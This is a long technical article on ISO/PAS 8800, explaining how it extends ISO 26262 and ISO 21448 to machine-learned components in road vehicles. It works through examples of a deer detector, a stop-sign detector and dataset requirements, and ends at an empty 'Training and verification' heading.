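# ISO/PAS 8800 and the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles

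## Why machine learning did not fit ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 (2011–2021)

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, in December 2024. It covers functions that engineers build by training a model on data, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians in camera images. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO issues ahead of a full International Standard and with a lower threshold of agreement. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on the older standards ISO 26262, which covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics and software, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. By 2021 car makers had ISO 26262 and a draft of ISO 21448, but no agreed way to show that a trained network was safe enough to rely on.

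### How ISO 26262 works

ISO 26262 is the car industry's adaptation of IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems. ISO published the first edition of its software part in November 2011 and replaced it in December 2018 with *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018). The standard covers hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour. Its scope clause excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing is wrong with it. This exclusion matters little for an airbag controller, but it leaves out most of the problem for a camera that has to recognise people.

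Work under the standard begins with a hazard analysis. For automatic emergency braking, engineers list the ways the function could malfunction and what would follow. For example, if the car brakes hard on a motorway with nothing ahead, the driver behind may run into it. They then rate each hazard by the probability of exposure to the situation, the driver's ability to control it and the severity of the outcome (Borg, Englund and colleagues, *Safely Entering the Deep*, 2018). Together, these ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D, with the strictest requirements at D. Hazards rated below A need only the company's normal quality management.

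Each hazard gets a safety goal, here that the car must not brake hard without cause, and the goal inherits the hazard's ASIL. Engineers break the goal down into functional requirements, then technical ones, then requirements for individual hardware and software components, and the ASIL passes down with them. They usually draw this process as a V, with specification and design running down the left side to the smallest software unit and testing running up the right. Each level of testing checks the work against the specification opposite it. At the end, an assessor should be able to trace any piece of safety-related code back to the hazard that made it necessary.

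The software part also contains tables that rate methods for each ASIL as "++" (highly recommended), "+" (recommended) or "o" (no recommendation either way). The methods include code inspection and structural coverage, which measures how much of the program the tests have executed. According to Verifysoft's *ISO 26262 Road Vehicles*, a page by a seller of coverage tools, branch coverage is highly recommended from ASIL B upwards. At ASIL D, so is a stricter measure, for which tests must show that every single condition in a decision can change its outcome. A developer may substitute an unlisted method, or leave a requirement unmet, with a rationale that stands up to evaluation. The standard therefore never formally ruled out machine learning, but developers who used it had to write such a rationale.

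ISO 26262 treats hardware and software differently. Electronic parts can fail at random, and engineers can measure how often. The standard sets numerical targets for these failures. According to the chipmaker Texas Instruments (2020), the targets are at most 100 FIT for ASIL B and C and at most 10 FIT for ASIL D, where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours.

Software has no equivalent target. A bug is a systematic failure, which has a definite cause and recurs under the same conditions until someone changes the design. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) describes measuring software safety through random failures as technically infeasible, and adds that it would not uncover the design problems behind the failures. ISO 26262 relies instead on what *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) calls the safety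 assurance principle. Under this principle, sufficient rigour in development reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level, and nobody has to state an error rate. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) describes an exception for products with a long record on the road. A developer may bypass the development process if the observed incident rate is low enough, below 1 FIT for ASIL D, but a newly trained network has no such record.

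### ISO 21448 and the hazard without a fault

A deer might step in front of a car with camera-based emergency braking on a country road in the evening, when the sun is low and straight ahead. In this example, the camera is clean and performs to its data sheet, the processor computes correctly, and the program has no bugs. But the glare has washed out the contrast, and the network that detects animals was trained on few images like this one. It gives the deer a low score, and the car does not brake.

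There was no malfunction during this drive, because the function did what its developers had built it to do. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and that danger comes from malfunctions.

ISO wrote a separate standard for such cases, published as a publicly available specification (2019) in January 2019 and as a full standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), in June 2022. Engineers call the subject SOTIF, after the title's initials. The draft that national standards bodies voted on in 2021, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), defines a functional insufficiency as either an insufficient specification or a performance limitation. If a system cannot handle an uncommon road sign because nobody thought of that sign, its specification is insufficient. The deer detector has a performance limitation because it is weak in glare.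 The same car would have stopped on an overcast day, so the low sun is the triggering condition, the circumstance that turns the weakness into dangerous behaviour.

To apply these definitions, developers use traffic statistics to set an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, such as one accident in a given number of kilometres. They look for insufficiencies and the conditions that might trigger them, then change the function by improving a sensor, restricting where the function operates or handing control back to the driver. They test known hazardous scenarios, estimate the risk from unknown ones, and continue to monitor the function once the cars are on the road. The drafters conceded that a functional insufficiency could also be considered a systematic fault, but they kept the two separate because the remedies differ.

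### A trained network on the V-model

ISO 21448 classifies the deer accident and identifies its cause, but it does not replace the V-model for software. Neural networks cause problems in that model from the first step, specifying requirements.

The software requirement is something like "detect animals on the road". For ordinary code, engineers would refine this until a programmer could implement it and a tester could check it. Salay and Czarnecki argue that people can define categories such as "pedestrian" only partly by rules and also need examples. This is why developers turn to machine learning. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) explain that data determine the behaviour of a learned algorithm, as instructions do for a classical one.

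Salay and Czarnecki argue that training data cannot serve as the specification. A specification covers every possible input, including infinitely many that nobody will test, whereas a training set contains only its own examples. Those examples may not represent real road conditions, and the dangerous cases are often rare. The data also becomes less representative as the world changes. Training does not count as verification either, because a network that agrees with its training data has only been fitted to it. They see some promise in partial specifications, which would define some of the required behaviour without completely defining a pedestrian.

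At a later stage of the V model, reviewers are supposed to read the design of the software unit. In conventional braking code, a reviewer might find a rule that compares distance with closing speed and object that the threshold is too low. A large neural network has hundreds of millions of numerical weights, and a reviewer cannot point to the one that is wrong. This problem is separate from the missing specification. Everyone is an expert on what a pedestrian looks like, as Salay and Czarnecki remark, so a reviewer could spot bad logic in a readable classifier even without a written requirement.

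Code coverage, which is measured on the right side of the V, is uninformative for neural networks. In a hand-written program, different situations take different branches, so a branch that no test has executed contains untested behaviour. A typical image network performs nearly the same sequence of multiplications and additions for every picture, and its output depends on the weights and the pixels. One photograph of an empty road at noon can therefore execute almost all of the code, but the resulting coverage of nearly 100% does not show how the network handles deer in glare. Engineers, including some from car and truck makers, discussed the problem with Borg and colleagues in six workshops in Sweden but left open what sufficient coverage of a network would mean.

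They also considered whether to treat a misclassification as a hardware failure and apply the hardware targets, since a network, unlike most software, has a measured error rate. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so a network that misread one image in a million would make a mistake about every nine hours. The target for hardware at ASIL D is one failure in 100 million hours. This comparison overstates the danger of isolated errors, because a single misread frame rarely causes an accident. But it also ignores the fact that errors of this sort are not random. In the evening sun, the network may miss a deer in every frame, and every car with the same software may miss it too. Adding a second copy of the network would not help, because it would make the same errors.

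### The study by Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), Rick Salay, Rodrigo Queiroz and Krzysztof Czarnecki made the first widely known attempt to assess the standard's software methods one by one. They counted 75 techniques in the software part, 34 of them at the software unit level, where a trained network would normally sit. They rated a technique "Ok" if developers could apply it directly to a learned component, "Adapt" if it needed changes, and "N/A" if it did not apply. About 40% were rated N/A. Much of the difficulty came from the standard's bias towards code that a programmer writes as a sequence of instructions.

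More than half of the techniques still applied in some form, so the standard was of some use for machine learning. But the figure gives every technique equal weight, and those that did not apply included the ones that connect a unit's behaviour to its requirements.

The three researchers made five recommendations:

- ISO should widen its definition of a hazard to include harm from the way people and vehicles interact, even without a malfunction.
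- It should require fault-detection techniques suited to machine learning, where the cause of a failure may be the training set or the shape of the network.
- It should set different requirements for functions that nobody can specify completely.
- It should not encourage end-to-end learning, in which one model goes all the way from sensor data to steering and braking, because such a model leaves no intermediate parts to which engineers could assign requirements.
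- It should describe its techniques by their purpose and maturity, so that a method for networks could take the place of a method for code.

Salay and Czarnecki returned to the subject in 2018 with a count of 83 methods and a way of weighting them. For each ASIL *a* they calculated

S(a) = Σ C(m)·R(m,a) / Σ R(m,a)

where the sums run over the methods *m* of one type. R is 2 for a highly recommended method and 1 for a recommended one, and C is 1 if the method remains usable and 0 if it does not. Averaged over the four ASILs, the usable shares were as follows.

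| Condition | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but a readable implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| A specification, but an unreadable implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

An opaque network removes about three quarters of verification but hardly affects testing, since a tester needs only inputs and expected outputs. A missing specification removes about half of both. The deer detector has both problems, a case the table leaves out. The share that remains for it is at most the lower figure in each column, 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

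ISO has since followed some of the advice from 2017. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, although ISO made it a separate standard and kept the narrow definition of hazard in ISO 26262. The software part of ISO 26262 has changed little. The 2018 edition's list of main changes includes trucks, motorcycles and cybersecurity but not machine learning, and ISO confirmed that edition in November 2024 instead of revising it. The warning against end-to-end learning is less persuasive now. In *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) see potential for better performance in end-to-end designs, particularly modular ones, and expect this to improve safety. The traceability objection remains, but fewer developers are likely to avoid these designs because of it.

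### The position in 2021

One way around the problem was to rely less on the network. Much of the discussion in the Swedish workshops concerned a "safety cage", a supervisor that monitors the network's inputs and switches to a conventional fallback when they look unlike the training data. The simple parts can then carry the high ASIL. This works where a conventional component can recognise danger or keep the car safe on its own. It works less well for the deer, because the supervisor would have to detect that glare had made the image unreliable, and the fallback would still have to find the animal or slow the car without that image.

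Of the 49 practitioners who answered Borg and colleagues' survey, 29 reported that their organisations found it particularly difficult to verify and validate features based on machine learning, and only 10 thought their organisations well prepared. In *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues warned that some vision algorithms may be "intrinsically unverifiable" against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety. This warning concerned formal proof, so it does not rule out evidence from tests. In March 2021 Delseny and colleagues, including members from Airbus, Continental and Renault, still listed specifiability, data quality, robustness and verifiability among the main challenges, although they considered only networks that stop learning before they go into service.

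The introduction to the 2021 draft of ISO 21448 states that the standard applies to machine learning. Its section on the subject is about six pages long, in a document of more than 170, and is in an annex that offers guidance but sets no requirements. Salay and Czarnecki had already observed that the early SOTIF work dealt with performance limits at the level of the vehicle and its safety concept, and had no counterpart to the software requirements of ISO 26262.

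The team behind the deer detector could therefore use ISO 21448 to correctly diagnose the problem as weak detection triggered by low sun. The obvious remedy was to retrain the network with more images taken in glare. But neither standard had requirements on how many images were needed, how to check the labels, which images to keep back for testing, or what score would be good enough, so the team had nothing to follow and an assessor had nothing to check on these points. The ISO/PAS 8800 project set out to fill this gap.

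## What the specification of December 2024 added

ISO registered the project behind ISO/PAS 8800 on 10 September 2021, under the title *Road Vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. Two weeks later ISO (2021) presented it to GRVA, the United Nations working party on automated vehicles. A full draft from ISO is dated 6 August 2024. ISO published the final 172-page document, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), on 13 December 2024.

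Simon Burton chairs the working group responsible for ISO/PAS 8800. In 2017 he and his colleagues argued that following ISO 26262 is not enough when a function consists of learned parameters, and that developers should build a structured safety case from first principles. The Gothenburg master's thesis *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles* (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026) traces the approach of ISO/PAS 8800 to this work.

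ISO can issue a PAS faster than a full International Standard, which suits a field that changes quickly, and it often develops the PAS into a standard once users have reported back. ISO already lists ISO/PAS 8800 for revision. Following it is voluntary, but a company that claims conformity must meet every requirement containing the word "shall". Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld count 49 such requirements, all in Clauses 7 to 15. These nine clauses fill 83 pages, so most of their text is explanation and advice. Each clause ends with a list of work products, the documents and results that an assessor can inspect. The eight annexes, A to H, are informative, so developers may ignore them.

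### Scope and division of labour

Developers apply ISO/PAS 8800 alongside the two older standards. *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* (Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2025) describes the specification's purpose as determining whether anyone can trust the AI system's decisions.

Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* that ISO 26262 still applies to parts of an AI system. It covers the complete vehicle function, all elements without AI, and any conventional component inside the AI system. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI system as a whole and the models in it. In the car that failed to brake for the deer, ISO 26262 would cover the brakes and the program that resizes the camera images, and ISO/PAS 8800 would cover the network that looks for animals. ISO 26262 also covers random faults in the chip that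 runs the network.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers some AI systems that ISO 21448 does not, because ISO 21448 applies only where safety depends on awareness of the surroundings, built up from sensors and processing. ISO's introduction gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance. The unit does not need to perceive the road, so ISO 21448 does not apply to it, but ISO/PAS 8800 does. Skoglund and colleagues likewise apply only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 to a network that estimates the charge of a car battery. ISO/PAS 8800 also applies when AI serves as a safety mechanism for another function.

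In ISO/PAS 8800, as in ISO 26262, safety means the absence of physical injury. The specification has only a few short sections on value alignment, the question of whether a system pursues what people actually want. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), a paper on language models in cars, finds the available solutions incomplete for such models.

The specification does not cover hazard and risk analysis. Engineers do this for the whole vehicle under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, then give the resulting safety requirements to the AI team. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that this assumes someone has already broken down the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI component, which may not have been done. The older standards do not provide that breakdown for level 3 systems, which drive themselves but may require the driver to take over.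 If the AI component's target has no sound basis, meeting it is weak evidence that the car is safe.

The choice between the two hazard analyses also matters. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) consider a car designed to offer hands-off driving on motorways. The car miscalculates its position and makes the offer on a road beside the motorway. Under ISO 26262 the hazard gets no ASIL, partly because exposure is low. Under ISO 21448 the same hazard needs further assessment, because somebody could be badly hurt and the driver might not regain control. The engineers, who work for the chipmaker Qualcomm, conclude that a missing ASIL does not exempt an AI component from ISO/PAS 8800.

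Two other documents overlap with the specification. ISO/IEC TR 5469, from January 2024, gives guidance on AI in safety functions for all industries and classifies AI technologies by how far existing standards can handle them. In *Navigating AI Safety with ISO 8800*, Mickle and Nelson (April 2025) expected the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440 to replace TR 5469. ISO/TS 5083 covers automated driving systems, and its Annex B applies ISO/PAS 8800 to them. It was still a draft in December 2024, and ISO published it in 2025.

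### From root cause to hazard

Engineers could already use ISO 21448 to describe the deer accident as weak detection triggered by low sun. Clause 6 of ISO/PAS 8800 adds a causal model, which the testing company UL describes as a cause-and-effect chain leading to the root causes of functional insufficiencies. According to Mickle and Nelson, the root causes in an AI model can be problems with the data, problems with the design, or gaps in the specified requirements.

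In the deer example, the data problem might be that the training set contained few images taken in glare. A design problem might have arisen when engineers simplified the network to fit the car's processor. Or the requirements may never have mentioned low sun. Any of these could produce the same AI error, a low score for the deer. The AI system then reports a clear road, and the car does not brake. Other errors have smaller effects. If the network misses the deer in one frame and finds it in the next, the braking function may lose only a fraction of a second. Clause 6 therefore classifies errors by their effect on safety.

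The model is useful because it links each kind of root cause to a clause with remedies: Clause 9 for requirements, Clause 10 for design and Clause 11 for data. Finding the cause is still not easy, since the team may have to retrain the network with more glare images and see whether the score improves.

### The AI safety life cycle

Clause 7 requires a safety plan and offers a reference life cycle, which Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld have redrawn. The cycle starts with the safety requirements passed down from the encompassing system, the larger vehicle system around the AI. The team refines them, designs the AI system and its components, prepares the data, trains the model and tests it, with safety analysis running alongside. The team then evaluates the assurance argument, the structured case that the AI system is safe enough. If the argument holds, the AI system goes into the vehicle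 and is tested and evaluated again before release.

This resembles the V-model, but with more routes back to earlier stages. If tests show that the AI system misses a requirement, the team can return to the design or the data, or to the people responsible for the vehicle. Skoglund and colleagues write that this may be necessary because suitable data can be hard to find, the model may not generalise to new conditions, or the evidence may be insufficient. The vehicle's designers can then restrict the conditions in which the function operates, or add a different kind of sensor.

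Clause 9 makes this an obligation in its "shall" sentences, which Hawkins (2025) reports in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a guide for the British standards body BSI. The team must define the input space in enough detail to begin work. Each refined requirement must trace either to something outside the AI system, such as a requirement from the vehicle or a critical scenario, or to a possible cause of an insufficiency. The team must also justify why the refined requirements are adequate. If the AI system does not fully meet them, or meets them only in part of the input space, the team must report this to the developers of the encompassing system. A deer detector that works except in low sun could still go into a car, as long as the vehicle's designers know about the gap and deal with it.

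Abbaspour and colleagues refine a requirement for the hands-off function, that the car use diverse sensing to confirm that it is on a permitted road. They use robustness, one of twelve safety-related properties in Annex D, to derive the requirement that accuracy fall by less than 1% when the satellite position is off by up to five metres. Safety analysis leads them to add a confidence score, which the system must compute at least five times a second. If the score drops below 0.80, the system must request, within 100 milliseconds, a safe state that alerts the driver and slows the car.

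The numbers are only illustrative, and such figures can easily conflict. One requirement is for at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five classifications a second, a system makes 180,000 in ten hours, so the 99% figure would permit 1,800 errors. The two limits make sense together only if they apply to different things, for example single outputs and sustained mistakes, and the requirement would have to define both.

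### Architecture, safety analysis and tools

Clause 10 requires the team to justify its choice of AI technology, define measures that reduce the risk from AI errors, and argue that those measures are effective. Annex G lists such measures, including redundant architectures, detection of inputs unlike the training data, and methods for making a model's confidence match its accuracy.

Skoglund and colleagues put a "safety cage", an idea Swedish engineers had discussed before 2021, around their battery estimator. A conventional monitor tracks voltage and temperature and can block the network's output before the battery overheats dangerously. The monitor falls under ISO 26262, but it frees the network from safety requirements only if it can catch every dangerous failure. In their analysis it could not, so the AI component still had to address some sensor faults, such as an estimate that sticks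 at a plausible value.

Clause 10 also requires the team to examine differences between the computers used for development and the one in the car. Engineers often shrink a network before installing it, and the smaller version may do worse on rare images even if its average score hardly changes.

Although hazard analysis is out of scope, Clause 13 requires a safety analysis of the AI system itself. Abbaspour and colleagues summarise its aims as finding faults and errors that could violate the safety requirements, identifying their causes and developing countermeasures. Many of the methods are old. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an unwanted event to combinations of causes, and failure mode and effects analysis works forwards from each part that might fail. Annex E contains an example of a newer method, STPA, which looks for unsafe control actions that can occur even when every part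 works. Skoglund and colleagues describe responding to a failed test by estimating the risk, finding the root cause and then changing the requirements, the model, the dataset or the development process.

Clause 15 deals with training frameworks and other software tools. A faulty labelling tool could misplace the boxes that mark thousands of pedestrians, and an error in the evaluation script could hide the mistake. Validas' *ISO/PAS 8800*, a page by a company that qualifies such tools, explains that the rules for tool confidence in Part 8 of ISO 26262 also apply here. Those rules depend on whether a fault in the tool could introduce or conceal an error in the product, and on how likely the developers are to notice.

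### Measures during operation

Clause 14 extends safety work beyond the sale of the car, because training data becomes outdated. Developers collect field data, evaluate new risks and periodically check whether the assurance argument still holds. Their countermeasures may include warnings in the car, guidance for drivers or a new version of the model.

Retraining that repairs one weakness can create another, because it changes weights that the network also uses for everything else. Abbaspour and colleagues report that any modified AI system needs renewed approval before it goes back into operation. This approval is a step in the manufacturer's own safety process, separate from a government's permission to sell the vehicle. Joyce and colleagues expect the interval between software changes to shrink from years to months or even weeks, so a manufacturer may have to repeat the validation many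 times during the life of one car.

### What remains of the software methods in ISO 26262

Annex C is an official gap analysis for machine learning, a counterpart to the 2017 study by Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki. Its seven pages cover Part 4 of ISO 26262, on system-level development, and Part 6, on software. The headings in ISO's draft of August 2024 use the words "tailoring and guidance" for Part 4 and "tailoring" for Part 6, so the drafters adapted the existing clauses instead of replacing them. Annex F supports this by discussing what could count as a software unit inside a neural network, since Part 6 applies many of its methods to units.

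Some of the methods in Part 6 still apply to AI components. According to Hawkins's account of Clause 12, developers have to derive tests for these components with an appropriate combination of methods from that part: analysing the requirements, grouping similar inputs, testing at boundary values and guessing likely errors from experience. None of these requires a tester to read the network. However, exida (2025), a company that assesses safety-related products, lists tracing a requirement to the place that implements it among the techniques that do not directly apply to typical AI models.

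Annex C is informative, so a developer who tailors Part 6 differently does not break a requirement. The developer still needs to show in the assurance argument that the result is safe.

### The assurance argument

ISO/PAS 8800 depends heavily on this argument because, according to its introduction, AI has so many uses and changes so fast that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" on processes or products that would reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The document concentrates instead on principles that each project uses to build its own argument.

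ISO/PAS 8800 requires the team behind the deer detector to address the points that the older standards left open, such as the number of glare images, and to justify its answers. It does not supply the figures, so two companies could conform with different thresholds, and an assessor has to judge their reasons as well as check their paperwork.

An assurance argument has a claim at the top, for instance that the network detects animals well enough for the braking function. Below it are narrower claims, the reasoning that connects them and, at the bottom, evidence. The argument also includes its context, such as the input space and assumptions about the rest of the car. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) notes that Clause 8 treats the argument as an activity spanning the whole life cycle, so a team should not wait until testing is over to start it. Clause 8 also distinguishes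 categories of evidence. Most of the evidence comes from the work products of the other clauses. Hawkins lists some of these as follows.

| Clause | Work products that can serve as evidence |
|---|---|
| 9, requirements | Definition of the input space; AI safety requirements; known insufficiencies and where in the input space they occur |
| 10, design | Architecture; development process; the implemented component |
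| 11, data | Dataset life cycle and its results; dataset requirements; safety analyses of the dataset |
| 12, testing | Verification report; the integrated AI system; validation report |

Clause 8 gives both numbers and qualitative reasoning a role. Mickle and Nelson illustrate the combination with a pedestrian detector that must miss a nearby pedestrian twice in a row less than once in a million hours. Suppose that engineers wanted to show this by test driving alone. If such double misses occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence that λ is below one in a million, this chance must be no more than 0.05 at that rate, which gives

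T ≥ −ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁶ ≈ 3 million hours

without a single double miss. A thousand cars driving day and night would need about four months, and a retrained network would have to start again. The result would also hold only for the mix of situations that these cars happened to meet. If few wheelchair users crossed their path, millions of clean hours would say little about wheelchair users. The two authors therefore add a qualitative requirement, that the developers demonstrate sufficient diversity among the pedestrians. Such reasoning cannot replace the error rate, but it gives some grounds for believing that the measured rate applies beyond the test.

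Annex B contains a 14-page example argument for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled data. In the draft, the example was for "an AI-based vehicle function", but the published title narrows this to "an AI system", in line with the division of labour. The draft marks assurance claim points, which are places in the argument where a developer should add reasons for confidence. It gives one example each for an assumption, a step of reasoning and a piece of evidence.

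For the deer detector, one assumption might be that the camera in the production car delivers images like those in the test set. A claim point there would call for a comparison of the two cameras. Another, for the test results in glare, might call for evidence that people outside the development team chose the images and that someone checked the labels. Without such support, an argument can look complete even though it rests on a weak test set.

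The team evaluates the whole argument before integration and again at later transitions. How much evidence is enough remains a matter of judgement, and ISO/PAS 8800 leaves each project to argue that its own evidence is sufficient. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld cite a 2018 case study of pedestrian detection in which Gauerhof and colleagues found no industry consensus on a sufficient "weight of evidence".

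## Applying the data and testing clauses in 2025

ISO/PAS 8800 lets developers argue for their own thresholds on each project, so they have had to look to worked examples to see what an adequate argument might contain. Two appeared in the first half of 2025. In January, BSI published Hawkins's guide, which follows a stop-sign detector from its safety requirements to its tests. In June, Skoglund and colleagues at the Swedish institute RISE presented their study of a network that estimates battery charge.

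### The dataset life cycle

Developers often fix faults in a learned component by changing the data rather than rewriting code. Clause 11 requires them to manage their datasets through a life cycle much like the one for software. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes this life cycle as another V-model. It starts with requirements, design and implementation, followed by verification and validation, and maintenance continues for as long as the dataset is in use.

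Safety analysis accompanies the first three of these stages. The team behind the deer detector would ask what could be wrong with its images and which AI safety requirement each defect might violate. HAZOP, an established technique, applies guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong". These might lead the team to notice that it has no images of deer at dusk, fewer in glare than in shade, or some with the wrong label. Each finding becomes a dataset requirement, such as a minimum number of images with the sun low and straight ahead.

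During design, the team decides whether images will come from real roads, simulation or alterations to existing pictures, and how to divide them between training and testing. Implementation is mainly collecting and labelling the images. The team then verifies the finished dataset against its written requirements and validates that it suits the intended use. For example, a dataset with the required number of deer could pass verification but fail validation because every deer came from the same park.

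Clause 11 also requires traceability between dataset requirements and AI safety requirements. In their 2026 paper on hands-off driving, Abbaspour and colleagues stress that this traceability must work in both directions. If the safety requirement for glare changes, the team can find the image counts that depend on it, and an assessor can trace an image count back to the safety requirement that made it necessary.

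The team derives further requirements from a list of properties, including accuracy, completeness, representativeness and independence. Independence means that no information leaks from one dataset into another. Putting neighbouring frames of one video into both the training set and the test set violates it, because the test images are then nearly identical to training images. The 2025 paper cites a study of nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public datasets used for online mapping. The same places appeared in the training and test data, and measured performance dropped significantly once the researchers used different places for each.

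Public datasets rarely include all the evidence that a safety argument needs. Abbaspour and colleagues examined the documentation of three widely used datasets, KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset. The documentation for all three describes sensor calibration and evaluation procedures well, but none of it includes an audited rate of labelling errors or explicit coverage targets. A company that builds on such data has to produce this evidence itself.

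The same paper shows how easily verification can be reduced to counting. One of its sample requirements calls for at least 10,000 images, all with labels, so a set of 11,000 images fails if only 9,500 have labels. This is a useful check on the labelling process, but the detector's safety depends more on whether 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the intended driving conditions. The paper says that reviewers should make sure they are, but it does not calculate whether they are.

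### Requirements for a stop-sign detector

Hawkins uses the example of an automated vehicle that reads road signs through a video camera. Conventional software prepares each image and rejects unusable ones. The AI then draws a box around each sign and identifies its type. A separate component combines the result with other information and decides whether to brake.

The chain of requirements starts with a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, for which Hawkins gives no figure. Engineers also consider the camera's frame rate and the distance the vehicle needs to stop. They arrive at three requirements for the learned component:

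- It must detect a stop sign on the planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must not detect one "with a probability > 99% per frame".
- It must place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

The second requirement could mean either that the detector's confidence in a false sign must stay below a limit or that 99% of frames must be free of false signs. If it means the latter, a detector processing 30 images a second could still report a false sign about every three seconds, and the decision component would have to filter these out.

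Hawkins does not work out what the 95% requirement implies for whole signs, but a short calculation reveals a problem. At 50 km/h, a vehicle covers 80 metres in about 5.8 seconds, during which the camera takes roughly 170 frames. Suppose the vehicle passes 100 stop signs, which gives 17,000 frames. A detector that misses eight scattered frames at each sign scores just over 95%, and the vehicle can stop every time. Now suppose that a different detector finds 95 of the signs in every frame but never finds the other five, perhaps because branches hide part of them. Its score is

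(17,000 − 5 × 170) / 17,000 = 95%

If the team pools the frames from all signs, this detector also meets the requirement, although it completely misses one stop sign in twenty. The original limit concerned missed signs, and frame accuracy alone does not determine how many signs the detector will miss. A safer requirement would apply to each sign, for instance that the detector must detect it in a set number of frames before the vehicle has to brake. Hawkins mentions that the system's architect can specify such a number, but the requirement he derives does not include one.

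### Mean average precision

To compare candidate models, developers want a single score. Hawkins uses mean average precision, or mAP, and requires at least 0.90. The metric starts from the overlap between the predicted box and the box that a human labeller drew:

IoU = area of overlap / area of union

A detection counts as correct if this ratio, the intersection over union, exceeds a chosen limit, often 0.5. Precision is the share of reported signs that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds. If developers lower the minimum confidence for reporting a sign, recall rises but precision usually falls. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision is the average of that area over the classes of sign. The requirement names stop signs, so the team has to report the score for that class, since an average over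 all classes could hide a poor result for one.

The team also has to justify using an mAP of 0.90 in place of the three original requirements. Hawkins proposes to calculate distances from the video and show that any box violating the mAP requirement also violates the 1.2-metre limit. But the safety argument depends on the converse, that position errors above 1.2 metres push the score below 0.90. The score cannot guarantee this because it is an average, which a few badly placed signs hardly change. A box can also fit the sign perfectly in the picture while the vehicle misjudges how far away the sign is.

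### Adapting German images for British roads

The score of 0.90 has to hold across six features of the environment:

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark |
| Part of the sign hidden | none, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe |

Hawkins then derives data requirements under four headings and checks them against about 52,000 images from German roads, in 43 classes of sign.

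| Heading | Example requirement | Check or remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images resemble those from the vehicle's camera, and all signs occur on UK roads | The cameras differ but perform comparably at the same resolution; the team removes signs that do not apply in the UK |
| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | The team trains its labellers and checks random samples |
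| Balance | Every sign in the UK regulations has the same number of samples | The team merges rare wildlife warnings into one class and discards surplus speed limits |
| Completeness | Samples cover every viable combination of the six features | The team adds synthetic images, mainly because heavy rain is scarce |

Removing German signs leaves only relevant images, but the data still lacks British signs that Germany doesn't use. The balance requirement covers every sign in the UK regulations, so a team that followed it literally would need more images from Britain.

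Completeness is harder still, as another calculation that is not in the guide shows. The six features have

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728

combinations, or 74,304 across 43 classes. This exceeds the number of images, even if no two images of the same class showed the same combination. The real target is lower, because some combinations are not viable and the team merged some classes. Synthetic images can fill part of the gap. But the team needs a list of the viable combinations before anyone can check the requirement, and Hawkins does not provide one.

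A more modest requirement would be for the dataset to include every pair of levels, such as high rain with a half-hidden sign. There are only 183 such pairs, and a single image covers 15 of them. But a dataset with all of them could still lack a dangerous combination of three, such as fog, low light and a partly hidden sign. Hawkins's test set includes that combination because experts consider it particularly challenging.

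Hawkins does not name his dataset, but its size and number of classes match those of the 51,840-image dataset that Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) present in *Man vs. Computer*. They kept 30 images of each physical sign, so their dataset covers just over 1,700 signs, or about 40 per class. They recorded the images in the daytime, so if this is the dataset, night scenes would have to come from elsewhere. They also cropped the images closely around the signs, whereas a detector has to find signs in a whole road scene.

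Stallkamp and colleagues put all 30 images of a sign into the same subset to keep the subsets independent. Hawkins sets aside 20% of the images in each class for internal testing, but does not say whether he keeps each sign's images together. If a team drew images one by one from a collection with 30 images of each sign, almost every sign would appear in both training and testing. The test score would then partly reflect how well the network recognized particular signs from its training data.

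### Training and verification

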